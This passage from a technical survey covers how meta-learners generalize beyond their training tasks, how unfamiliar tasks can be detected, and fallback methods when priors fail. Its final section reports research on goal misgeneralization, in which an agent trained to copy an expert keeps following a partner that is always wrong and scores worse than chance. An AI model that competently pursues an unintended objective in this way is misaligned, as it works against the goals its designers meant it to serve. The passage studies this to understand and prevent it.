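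In reinforcement learning, the best-known attempt is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), a memory-based learner trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that it had not trained on. Both improved over repeated trials, and on most of the tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people. One version of the comparison scales each score by the best that AdA or the human players achieved, so it shows how quickly they improved but not which was better. The main result is a median over the 30 tasks, which can hide complete failures on some.

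AdA was tested on new tasks in the same simulated world it trained in. These tests were broader than the held-out tests in earlier benchmarks but of the same kind, and they didn't measure whether the agent could adapt to a different world. Hoppmann and Scholz still use AdA as their main example of a large-scale generalist agent in their 2026 survey, and attribute its abilities partly to an automated curriculum, which selects training tasks as the agent learns. Training on more kinds of task doesn't always help weaker methods, as MAML's results on Meta-World showed.

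### What remains outside a broad distribution

Training can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, distinguish generalization in what a model learns, how it learns it and how it applies it. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer was trained on thousands of tasks, but it always learned from labelled examples and always applied what it learned by labelling another image. Its training would not prepare it to learn the same classification from a written rule. Language models can often learn from instructions, explanations or examples, presumably because their training text contains all of these.

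Broader training therefore extends the range of tasks a learner can handle, sometimes greatly, but the experiments give no reason to think that it removes the limits. It can also make those limits harder to find, because researchers often can't tell whether a very large training set already contained a test task. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) proposes meta-training on several smaller datasets from known domains instead, so that researchers can control which tasks are new.

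### The cost on familiar tasks

A broad learner usually needs more examples to learn a familiar task, because it has more possibilities to rule out. In Goddard and colleagues' setup, a transformer trained on a 15° cap can guess the centre of the cap before seeing any examples, with an expected squared error of at most 0.07, while a learner trained on the whole sphere can do no better than answer zero, with an error of 1. In their tests, transformers trained on small caps beat least squares on familiar tasks when the context was short, while those trained on large caps did about as well as least squares. With long contexts, however, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on familiar tasks.

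For Raventós and colleagues' transformers, generality also came with lower accuracy on the listed functions. Transformers trained on more than about 64 functions did worse on these than the list predictor would have. The difference disappears for very long lists, because the list predictor then approaches ridge regression.

Broad meta-training can also be slow or fail. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps before it suddenly began to learn from its context. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs with very many tasks had still not left it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. The researchers could remove the plateau by using the same label assignment for a fraction of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first.

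Scrambling the images also prevented the transformer from using any prior information about how images are structured. Kirsch and colleagues partly solved this by passing each image through a network already trained on photographs, then scrambling that network's output instead of the pixels. Accuracy on the colour photographs rose from 19% to about 45% after roughly 100 examples, and the transformer could still learn the other image collections.

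## How can a task outside the training distribution be detected?

A learner can be certain about its task and still be wrong, because its posterior only gives the probability of each training task relative to the others. Detecting an unfamiliar task requires a separate test of whether the data look like what the training task it considers most likely would produce. Such tests can work well when the learner's predictions fail on the new task, but the learner may never take the actions that would reveal the difference.

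### Why certainty is a poor alarm

In the two-armed bandit analysed earlier, the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one trained task and the reverse in the other, while the real arms' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose the agent has pulled the first arm 20 times, with 12 successes and 8 failures. Each success multiplies the odds of the first task by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, so the four extra successes raise the odds from even to $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 99.98% to the first task.

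Under that task, the expected number of successes is 18, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20\times0.9\times0.1}\approx1.34$. The actual count of 12 is about 4.5 standard deviations lower. The exact binomial probability of 12 or fewer successes is about 1 in 2,400. The posterior still favors the first task because the second fits even worse, but comparing the count directly with the prediction shows that the first fits poorly too.

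Trained networks can make the same mistake. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) had small transformers continue a sequence many times using their own predictions, then measured the frequencies in each completed sequence. The spread of those frequencies shows which tasks the network treats as possible. One transformer was trained on draws from only eight urns of balls. After 16 draws from a new urn, the belief recovered this way still matched the posterior over the original eight. In a regression version, the recovered belief on unfamiliar functions matched neither the posterior over the training functions nor the one over all possible functions. The researchers don't know whether the network or their method was responsible.

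### Comparing the data with the predictions

The bandit check needs enough pulls to distinguish a task outside the training distribution from an unlucky run on a task within it. The table gives the strictest useful rule that keeps false alarms below 5%, assuming the agent makes every pull on the first arm and runs the check once.

| Pulls | Alarm if successes are at most | False alarms when the arm pays 0.9 | Detection when it pays 0.6 |
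|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 10 | 6 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.3% | 95% |

With only ten pulls, the check misses the unfamiliar task more than a third of the time. Checking after every pull would catch some cases sooner but create more chances for a false alarm. If rewards were deterministic, one contradictory result would be enough to detect the unfamiliar task.

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, developed a similar check for in-context learners whose trained tasks nobody can list. It needs the model's outputs, their probabilities and some real examples kept out of the context. The procedure is as follows:

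1. Give the model the context examples and let it generate more, adding each one to the context. As the context grows, the model should settle on one explanation of the data.
2. Have the model generate a new dataset from this extended context.
3. Calculate the average surprise, $g$, of both the generated dataset and the real held-out examples. Surprise is the negative log probability per token.
4. Repeat this $M$ times and calculate

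$$p=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\{g_i(\text{generated})\ge g_i(\text{real})\}$$

A small $p$ means that the model usually assigns lower probability to the real data than to data it generated itself. The user flags the task if $p$ is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. A version that needs less compute skips the first step and uses only the original context.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on simple random functions and then gave it much more irregular ones. The version of the detector that needs less compute had a false-alarm rate close to the chosen level at every context length. The full version caught more of the unfamiliar functions, and its false alarms became rarer as the context grew.

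They also tested Llama-2-7B on two language tasks it could do, sentiment and topic classification, and two on which it barely beat guessing. The full version of the check distinguished the two pairs better than chance at every alarm level they tried. This shows that the check can predict poor performance, but a model can also do poorly on a familiar task.

A mismatch between the model and the task can take many examples to detect. In one regression task, the simpler version of the check needed about 100 examples, because the model's early predictions were broad enough to include the data. The full version is meant to reduce this problem by testing one explanation at a time.

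A check on the whole history can also miss a recent change. If the bandit's first arm pays 90 times in 100 pulls, as predicted, and then only 12 times in the next 20, the total is 1.8 standard deviations below the prediction, while the last 20 pulls alone are 4.5 below.

### Prediction errors in dynamics and rewards

For an agent in a larger environment, the corresponding test needs a learned model that predicts what each action will do. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and monitored its errors. Their method, RIQN, adds up these errors with the CUSUM algorithm, which in its standard form is

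$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+e_t-\bar e-\Delta)$$

where $e_t$ is the current error, $\bar e$ the normal error and $\Delta$ an allowance for noise. The total returns to zero during normal operation and grows when errors stay high, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. The user has to choose both $\Delta$ and the threshold, which is hard without knowing how large the change will be.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid a hand-set threshold. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts an internal state $z_t$ from the history $h_t$ and the current image $x_t$. They treat an observation as normal if

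$$D(h_t)\le D(h_0)-D(h_0,x_t)$$

where $D(\cdot)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's full prediction $p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ to its prediction from the inputs in brackets, and $h_0$ is an empty history. The left side measures how much the new image changes what the model expected from its history. The right side measures how much the image helps when there is no history. The researchers report an advantage over RIQN in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks.

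Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The simplest version of their own detector scores a transition by its surprise, $e_t=-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and compares this with normal runs at the same time step:

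$$z_t=\frac{|e_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score at step $t$ across normal runs. The detector then averages the last 20 values of $z_t$. A second version also predicts each transition backwards and uses the difference between the two scores. This version had an AUROC of 0.958, meaning that a score from an altered run exceeded one from a normal run about 96% of the time. At a setting that caught 95% of altered steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. The simpler version did not differ significantly on either measure, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

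Episodes lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, so a false-alarm rate of one step in eight would be too high for an agent that had to stop at every alarm. Waiting for a longer run of high scores would reduce false alarms but delay detection. The 20-step averaging window is already twice as long as the lifetime of an agent with ten pulls.

Comparing errors at the same time step matters because prediction errors often rise during a normal episode. When the researchers compared late steps with early ones, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a change in normal runs. In earlier work that Mittag and colleagues cite, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance, after correcting for time step. A meta-learner's errors should instead start high and fall as it adapts to the task. A detector calibrated on the errors of a fully adapted agent could therefore raise an alarm at the start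 of every task.

All three studies tested ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which train on one environment and don't infer a new task in each lifetime. Their detectors monitor observations and transitions but not rewards, so they would probably miss the change that made the RL² ant fail, where only the rewarded direction was different. A meta-learner needs a detector that also predicts rewards.

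*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* describes a suitable model. It predicts the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$ from the state, the action and a task vector $\phi$, which the agent adapts by gradient descent to lower the loss

$$-\log \hat p(s',r\mid s,a;\theta,\phi)$$

This loss could also help detect a task outside the training distribution, especially if the agent calculates it on data it has not yet used for adaptation. But the loss falls as the model learns the new task, and the adapted vector $\phi$ may still be unlike any that the policy has trained on. The policy can then act badly even though the loss is low.

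### How unusual is the inferred task?

A detector can look for such unfamiliar vectors directly. One simple method records the task vectors from meta-training, calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far a new vector lies from them:

$$d^2=(\phi-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)$$

A detector that monitors the agent's internal state needs no outcomes beyond those the agent used to infer the task, but it can only detect novelty that the state preserves. In the bandit, a learner that stores only its posterior is almost certain that it faces the first task after 12 successes in 20 pulls, just as it would be after 18, so its belief state looks ordinary in both cases. If the learner also stored the counts, the detector could distinguish the two cases. Mikulik and colleagues found that some networks retain information that an ideal agent discards, but meta-training doesn't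 ensure that they keep the information needed to detect an unfamiliar task.

Published density methods often detect unusual data points within a task rather than unusual tasks. For example, Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, meta-trained a network so that a mixture of Gaussians could separate normal from unusual data points, given a few normal examples. They report better detection than existing methods on six datasets.

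*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to whole episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses the episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong baselines and used roughly 600 times less computation. Tasks with similar averages could still differ in the order of events, though the similarity score may detect some of these differences.

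Measuring how unusual the agent's states and actions are could also detect cases that prediction-error methods miss. An agent may enter an unvisited part of the environment where each transition is still easy to predict. Mittag and colleagues added a score for unusual states and actions, but it brought no discernible benefit on the changes they tested.

### When several networks disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same problem. If $f_k(x)$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction, their disagreement is

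$$v(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

Detecting an unfamiliar task with an ensemble requires training $K$ networks but no knowledge of the outcome, so the ensemble can flag the task before the agent acts. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) found that ensembles trained on different samples of the data tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ensembles were the best of three methods at detecting altered physics and corrupted observations. Both studies concern ordinary reinforcement learning, not meta-learning.

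Meta-learned networks may agree only because they have all learned the same task prior. After 12 successes in 20 pulls, every network that matches the Bayesian predictor will predict about a 90% chance of another success. The networks would have seen histories like this in training, since about 400 in every million runs of 20 pulls on an arm that succeeds 90% of the time contain 12 or fewer successes.

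Ensembles can also raise false alarms. Lange and Sprekeler found that networks trained on identical tasks behaved very differently from one another near the boundary between exploring and not exploring, so they would disagree there even on a familiar task.

### Are the learner's predictions coherent?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models update their predictions consistently. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions $p$ for the outcomes $Z$ must satisfy the martingale property:

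$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Imagined data contain no new information, so they should not change the prediction on average. For example, a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3 after three heads in four flips. Adding an imagined head raises the next prediction to 5/7, and adding an imagined tail lowers it to 4/7. Weighted by the learner's probabilities for heads and tails, the average is still $\frac23\cdot\frac57+\frac13\cdot\frac47=\frac23$.

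Falck and colleagues had each model extend a dataset many times, then checked whether the generated outcomes drifted. They compared the results with the range that a standard Bayesian model produced. The test needs only the model's own samples. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100 more, more models fell outside the range. On normally distributed numbers, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated.

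This test can miss unfamiliar tasks and flag familiar ones. A Bayesian learner with a badly wrong prior passes because its updates are coherent whatever the data are. The bandit agent that is wrongly certain of the first task would also pass. Language models, however, can fail on coin flips, even though these are a familiar task. Falck and colleagues designed the test to find out whether in-context learning is Bayesian, and it is better suited to that purpose.

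Even there, a failure may matter little in practice. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian learner even if its answers change with the order of the examples. *Position* (2025) reports a small violation in prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The networks' predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few imagined steps and then stabilized.

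The test is also harder to run on agents. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) notes that the test can't be applied directly to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer because it requires the transformer's own predictions of future data. The researchers built two variants of the transformer that can generate such data.

### Evidence that never arrives

An agent's actions determine what data any of these detectors receive. In the earlier example where the bandit's real arms yield 0.9 and 0.95, checking the rewards from the first arm could not reveal that the second is better. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about theory, noting that the data in meta-reinforcement learning are not a fixed sample because they depend on the learner's own parameters.

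Sparse rewards cause a similar problem. In Xiong and colleagues' navigation task, an agent that keeps following one path left and finds nothing can't rule out that the task is one from training, because the goal could be elsewhere on the left. It could tell that the task was new only after finding no reward anywhere in the region where goals were located during training.

A learner can succeed on a task that a detector correctly flags as outside the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), a transformer trained separately on three cosine waves of different frequencies predicted their weighted sums with negligible error, although these sums had zero probability in training. A density detector might flag such a task, but a check on prediction errors would not.

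## What can a meta-learner fall back on when its prior fails?

Detecting an unfamiliar task only helps if the learner can then do something other than follow its prior. Designers can prepare before deployment by training the learner on harder or stranger tasks than they expect. They can also give it a way to respond on the new task, such as choosing among several trained policies, retraining its policy, or switching to a standard algorithm. Xiong and colleagues continued gradient training of RL² and VariBAD on new tasks, but allowed millions of time steps per task. Other methods need much less data, mostly because they assume more about how new tasks can differ from old ones.

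### Training on the hardest tasks

Ordinary meta-training maximizes average reward, so a learner can do very badly on a few difficult tasks without lowering its score much. AdMRL, the method that *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* introduces, searches for those tasks and trains on them. It assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in a known type of reward function with adjustable parameters $\psi$. The agent learns a model $\phi$ of the dynamics. Given a new reward function, it can train a policy inside this model without any new experience. The objective is

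$$\min_\phi\max_\psi\big[\eta(\pi^*_\psi,\psi)-\eta(\hat\pi_{\phi,\psi},\psi)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the return in the real environment, $\pi^*_\psi$ is the best policy for the task, and $\hat\pi_{\phi,\psi}$ is the policy that looks best in the model. The difference is the reward the agent loses because its model is wrong.

Training alternates between improving the model and changing the task. The agent collects real experience on the current task, improves its model and finds a nearly optimal policy. It then adjusts $\psi$ in the direction that increases the gap fastest, so that the model's errors hurt performance more on the next task.

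In the ant experiment, $\psi$ is a two-dimensional target velocity, and the test targets extend beyond the trained range. AdMRL lost less reward on the new targets than two versions of the same method that drew their 20 training tasks at random. Its model also predicted the ant's movements on these tasks more accurately. This is probably because the search soon moves to the edge of the trained range, as it did in a related experiment with three parameters, while random sampling rarely picks tasks there.

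AdMRL also beat MAML and PEARL, but this comparison is less informative because AdMRL is given the reward function of each new task, while the other two have to infer the task from experience. According to the paper, worst-case performance is hard even to define without a known family of rewards. The method also doesn't prepare an agent for a change in dynamics, since all its training tasks have the same dynamics.

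*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) maximizes the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the return on the single worst task. The direct method, CVaR-ML, trains only on the worst tasks in each batch, which discards most of the data. It failed to learn at all on the simulated robots. The paper's own algorithm, RoML, instead samples difficult tasks more often, and it made each baseline more robust without changing the baseline's settings. Average return also rose in some experiments, so training for hard tasks doesn't always hurt performance on ordinary ones.

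RoML's objective still depends entirely on the training distribution. If $R(M)$ is the return on task $M$, an equivalent definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_q\sum_M q(M)R(M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(M)\le \frac{p(M)}{\alpha}$$

where $q$ is any distribution over tasks that satisfies the limit. Training for the worst 5% therefore prepares an agent for deployment in which any task may become up to 20 times as common. A task with zero probability in training still counts for nothing.

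### Training several agents and choosing among them

Ajay and colleagues extend this kind of training to tasks outside the training distribution. Their method, DiAMetR, invents such tasks, and it prepares for several sizes of shift because nobody knows the right one in advance. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary RL² agent on the training tasks and store its experience.
2. Train a generative model on that experience. An encoder compresses the record of a task into a short vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into a reward function or a rule for the dynamics. Typical training tasks have vectors near zero, and more extreme vectors produce invented tasks.
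3. Choose a series of limits $\epsilon$ on how far tasks may shift, and train a separate agent for each. An adversary proposes a distribution $q$ of tasks on which the agent adapts poorly, and the agent practises on them. The agent's objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,M)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$$

4. After deployment, treat the agents as the arms of a bandit. Thompson sampling picks one agent, runs it for a whole lifetime on a new task, and updates the estimate of its average reward.

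For tasks outside the training distribution, DiAMetR used nine agents trained with limits from 0 to 0.8 and had 250 lifetimes to choose among them. One test was the ant search, with the hidden targets moved outwards in rings. In the others, a robot had to navigate in stronger wind than in training, find an object with its gripper, or push a block to a hidden place. DiAMetR beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX on the shifted tasks, and its lead grew with the size of the shift, although its own performance fell too. Giving the other three methods 250 lifetimes of extra training on the new tasks hardly changed their scores, but their original meta-training had been 150 times as long.

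Choosing an agent is much quicker than learning a new policy. In a simple navigation task, ordinary reinforcement learning needed more than a million time steps to solve the new tasks, while DiAMetR needed 30,000 to choose an agent, which then found each new goal within one episode. This speedup depends on a steady supply of tasks from the same shifted distribution. A robot that faces a single unfamiliar task has no other tasks to test its agents on.

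The invented tasks also have to resemble the real ones. Ajay and colleagues built strong assumptions into the decoder, either that the agent earns reward for being near a particular point or that changes in dynamics add a constant push. When they used a generic decoder instead, performance on the shifted tasks fell. The method could generate tasks with more distant targets because its designers had, in effect, built in the assumption that tasks differ in where the target is. It would not have generated a task that rewards something else.

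### The cost of preparing for the wrong shift

The earlier goal-search example, with its ten usual places and 90 unusual ones, shows roughly how much the choice of $\epsilon$ matters. A robust agent trains as if the unusual places were more common. The table gives the average number of episodes each agent needs to find the goal.

| Share of unusual goals the agent trained for | 1% in the test | 11% in the test | 41% in the test | 90% in the test |
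|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no added robustness) | 17 | 54 | 167 | 351 |
| 11% | 22 | 38 | 84 | 160 |
| 41% | 36 | 45 | 72 | 117 |
| 90% (searches everywhere equally) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Moderate robustness takes few extra episodes here. The agent trained for a share of 11% needs five more episodes than the standard agent if nothing changes, but 83 fewer if the share rises to 41%. The agent that searches everywhere equally is a poor choice unless the shift is extreme.

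Ajay and colleagues derive a general formula for this cost. If the actual share of unusual goals is $u$ and the agent trained for a share $v$, its extra search time in this example is

$$\Big(c+\frac1c-2\Big)\sqrt{900\,u(1-u)},\qquad c^2=\frac{u/(1-u)}{v/(1-v)}$$

The expression is the same for $c$ and $1/c$, so for a given test distribution, overestimating the odds of an unusual goal by some factor does as much harm as underestimating them by that factor. With enough agents at closely spaced levels, at least one will have a $c$ near 1. But training more agents takes more memory, and choosing among them takes more trials.

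The robot experiments showed the same pattern. Choosing an agent after deployment worked better than fixing a moderate level of robustness in advance, and the most robust agent did poorly when the shift was small. With dense rewards, one moderate level worked about as well as choosing after deployment, probably because the agent could find its way to the target without having practised searching that far out.

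Another version trained each agent on a mostly separate range of tasks. It succeeded almost every time when the test targets lay in separate rings, but did no better than RL² when the targets could be anywhere from the centre outwards. The best set of agents therefore depends on the shape of the shift as well as its size, and Thompson sampling can only choose from the agents the designers have trained.

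### Retraining the policy with relabelled experience

MIER, the method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, can retrain its policy after deployment with data from the adaptable model of dynamics and rewards described in the section on detection. It does so if the task vector that fits the new task is unlike those the policy was trained on.

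The agent first collects 200 to 400 transitions on the new task and fits the model to them. It then takes states it visited during meta-training, chooses new actions for them with its current policy, and uses the model to predict the resulting states and rewards under the new task. The policy trains mainly on these relabelled transitions, with a small share of real ones. Small errors accumulate and make long simulations unreliable, so MIER predicts only one step ahead from a state the agent actually visited.

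Suppose a simulated cheetah has learned to run at up to 1.5 metres per second and now has to run at 3. Its stored experience still shows how actions change its speed, so once the model has learned the new reward, MIER can calculate the reward each old transition would have earned on the new task.

After training on speeds of 0 to 1.5, MIER did better at speeds of 2.5 to 3 than every method it was compared with. It also did much better than earlier methods when an ant trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle had to move in the remaining quarter, though its scores fell towards the middle of that quarter. In a third kind of test, some joints had reversed controls, including one joint that had always worked normally in training. On the cheetah, adapting the task vector was enough to beat the earlier methods, and relabelling improved the result further. On the ant, MIER was only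 about as good as PEARL until it relabelled its experience. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

In *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation*, Peng, Zhu and Jiao (2021) criticize MIER for being slow, reporting that it took more than 500 seconds to adapt. MIER also has to keep its training data available. Their alternative, FLAP, uses a learned network to predict the policy's last layer directly from recent experience. It assumes that a good policy for any new task is a weighted combination of features the agent already has. FLAP matched or beat earlier methods, including MIER, on all the out-of-distribution tests except the ant with reversed joints. Since it did this without retraining its policy, most of these tests may not have been far enough from training to need a fallback like MIER's.

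MIER's consistency is also limited in practice, because gradient descent can keep improving the model only with data that the agent has collected. In the speed and direction tests, every step gives some information about the reward. If the reward were somewhere the policy never visits, the model would have no example of it, and relabelling old transitions would only add more predictions of zero reward.

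### Checking each step of a learned optimizer

A learned optimizer can fall back on a standard one at every step. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020) does this for convex problems, where any minimum is a global one. Let $T(x)$ be the result of one step of a standard method from the point $x$. At a solution the standard method stays where it is, so the distance $\|x-T(x)\|$ measures how much is left to solve. The learned optimizer proposes a point $y$, and the algorithm accepts it only if

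$$\|y-T(y)\|\le\rho\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1 and $\mu$ is a reference value, such as the same distance at the last accepted point. If $y$ fails the test, the algorithm discards it and takes the standard step.

The algorithm is guaranteed to converge however badly the learned optimizer behaves, provided the standard method suits the problem. Each accepted learned step reduces the reference distance by at least the factor $\rho$, and a standard step never increases it. If the algorithm accepts infinitely many learned steps, the distance therefore goes to zero. If it eventually stops accepting them, only the standard method remains, and that method converges on its own.

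Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, compare losses instead, which is simpler and takes less computation. They prove that their version converges and report that it converged much better in practice than the 2020 method.

The earlier learned rule, which subtracts 0.5 times the gradient, shows what a guard does. On the loss $\frac12cw^2$ with $c=2$, the learned rule reaches the minimum in one step, while a cautious standard rule with a step size of 0.1 reduces $w$ by a fifth, so the guard keeps the learned step. With $c=5$, the learned step more than doubles the loss and the standard step cuts it to a quarter, so the guard switches to the standard step. With $c=25$, both steps increase the loss, and the guarantee no longer applies because the standard rule doesn't suit the problem either.

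An optimizer can evaluate a proposed step and discard it, using only some extra computation, but an agent acting in the world often can't test an action without taking it. To screen out bad actions in a similar way, a robot would need to predict reliably what each action will do, which is hard on an unfamiliar task.

### Limiting harm while the agent learns

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, limit the harm that a frozen agent may do while it adapts. Each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the user sets a budget $\delta$ for each episode. Over $K$ episodes with total rewards $G_k$ and total costs $C_k$, the agent should solve

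$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[G_k]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C_k]\le\delta\ \text{ for every }k$$

The constraint covers early episodes too, so the agent can't make up for a dangerous start by behaving safely later. The training method, SCARED, penalizes only the episodes that go over budget, and keeps raising the penalty while the worst episode is over. The agent sees how much of its budget remains, so the user can make it bolder or more careful without retraining.

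In one test, SCARED had to find a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 25 invisible obstacles. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test. As SCARED gained experience on a new grid, its reward rose and its cost fell. It also earned more reward when its cost limit was higher, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. Similar tests with simulated robots gave similar results. SafeMeta, a method that updates its weights during adaptation, earned more reward on the running tasks than the other comparison methods but didn't reduce its violations.

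Moeini and colleagues prove that the stable points of their training procedure are exactly the policies that solve the constrained problem. The proof covers only the training problem, so it doesn't bound the cost on an unfamiliar task. They also show that the overlap between training and test grids vanishes as the obstacles become more concentrated. At any finite concentration, however, every layout has some probability under the training distribution, so the test grids can still appear in training, though rarely. An agent could still exceed its budget if a new task contained a hazard that behaved unlike the obstacles it had encountered in training.

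The budget also permits some harm. An agent that can't see obstacles has to hit a few to learn where they are. A budget of ten collisions may be reasonable for a simulated robot but not for a real one. Moeini and colleagues recommend human oversight and other safety measures, because the method can't account for hazards the cost signal leaves out.

### Assumptions, costs and risks compared

The methods differ most in what they require of a new task.

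| Method | What it assumes about the new task | Effect on familiar tasks | Risk on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdMRL | Familiar dynamics and a known reward function | Good average return across the trained range | Acts on a model that may be wrong |
| RoML | Some probability in training | Average return sometimes rises | No new response if training left the task out |
| DiAMetR | The generator can invent similar tasks, and many more will follow | At least as good as RL² once it has chosen an agent | Tries unsuitable agents before it finds a good one |
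| MIER | A short trial reveals the dynamics and rewards | Comparable to earlier methods without relabelling | Starts with an unsuitable policy, then may trust a wrong model |
| Guarded optimizer | A standard method works on it | Extra computation for the check | Little, because it can discard bad steps |
| SCARED | The agent can observe costs like those in training | Less reward when the budget is small | Some harm within the budget, or more if its learned caution doesn't transfer |

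Making an agent robust to new tasks can also make it more dangerous. In ordinary reinforcement learning, robust training tends to produce cautious behaviour. Ajay and colleagues point out that DiAMetR's objective instead teaches an agent to explore more widely. That helps when a target is farther out than it was in training, but a household robot that searched every unfamiliar place could break something. Adding a cost budget like SCARED's to DiAMetR would be a natural way to limit this risk.

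DiAMetR and MIER could also compensate for each other's weaknesses. One of DiAMetR's wide-searching agents might find a reward that MIER's policy would never reach, and MIER could then use that experience to train a policy that none of DiAMetR's agents has. Both methods would still need the new task to last longer than a bandit with ten pulls.

DiAMetR and guarded optimizers don't need a separate detector for unfamiliar tasks, because DiAMetR chooses a policy by reward and a guarded optimizer runs its own test at every step. MIER does need one, because retraining on every familiar task would waste the speed that meta-training provides. A false alarm would add several minutes of computation, while a missed detection would leave MIER with a policy that doesn't fit the task.

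The reinforcement-learning experiments all used grid worlds or simulated robots, so they are weak evidence about large language models. In principle, choosing among several models by their results requires only access to their outputs and a way to score them. Retraining like MIER's requires access to the weights and a model of the new task good enough to generate training data.

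## When does a meta-learner competently pursue the wrong objective?

A meta-learner can competently pursue the wrong objective when two objectives required the same behaviour throughout its training but require different behaviour on a new task. If its skills still work on the new task, it may use them to pursue the unintended objective. In the clearest known case, an agent that had learned to copy an expert kept copying when researchers replaced the expert with a partner that was always wrong.

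### An agent that followed the wrong partner

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground and obstacles. In each episode, the agent has to discover that episode's rewarding order, which is a cycle that works in either direction. The first sphere the agent enters earns 1 point. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. After a mistake, the sphere it just entered counts as a new start.

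With five spheres there are 12 possible cycles, so a guess is right one time in 12. During training, the agent could avoid guessing by watching a scripted expert that visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert disappeared and reappeared at random, so the agent also had to remember what it had seen. The agent got no reward for following the expert, but an additional training loss trained it to predict the expert's position, which encouraged it to attend to the expert.

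The agent is a recurrent black-box meta-learner that, like RL², receives its last reward as an input. In 1,000 test trials, it copied the expert's direction in every correct cycle it completed.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the same agent in turn with the original expert, a partner that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used 100 random seeds for each partner, and each partner stayed for the whole episode. Videos on the paper's project page show the agent doing about as well as the expert when the two are together. With the anti-expert, the agent kept following while the penalties accumulated, and scored far worse than a random policy.

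Doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 in total, so the agent's navigation skills made its score worse. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view vertically, the same agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was capability misgeneralization, and the agent would have lost few points, if any, because of it.

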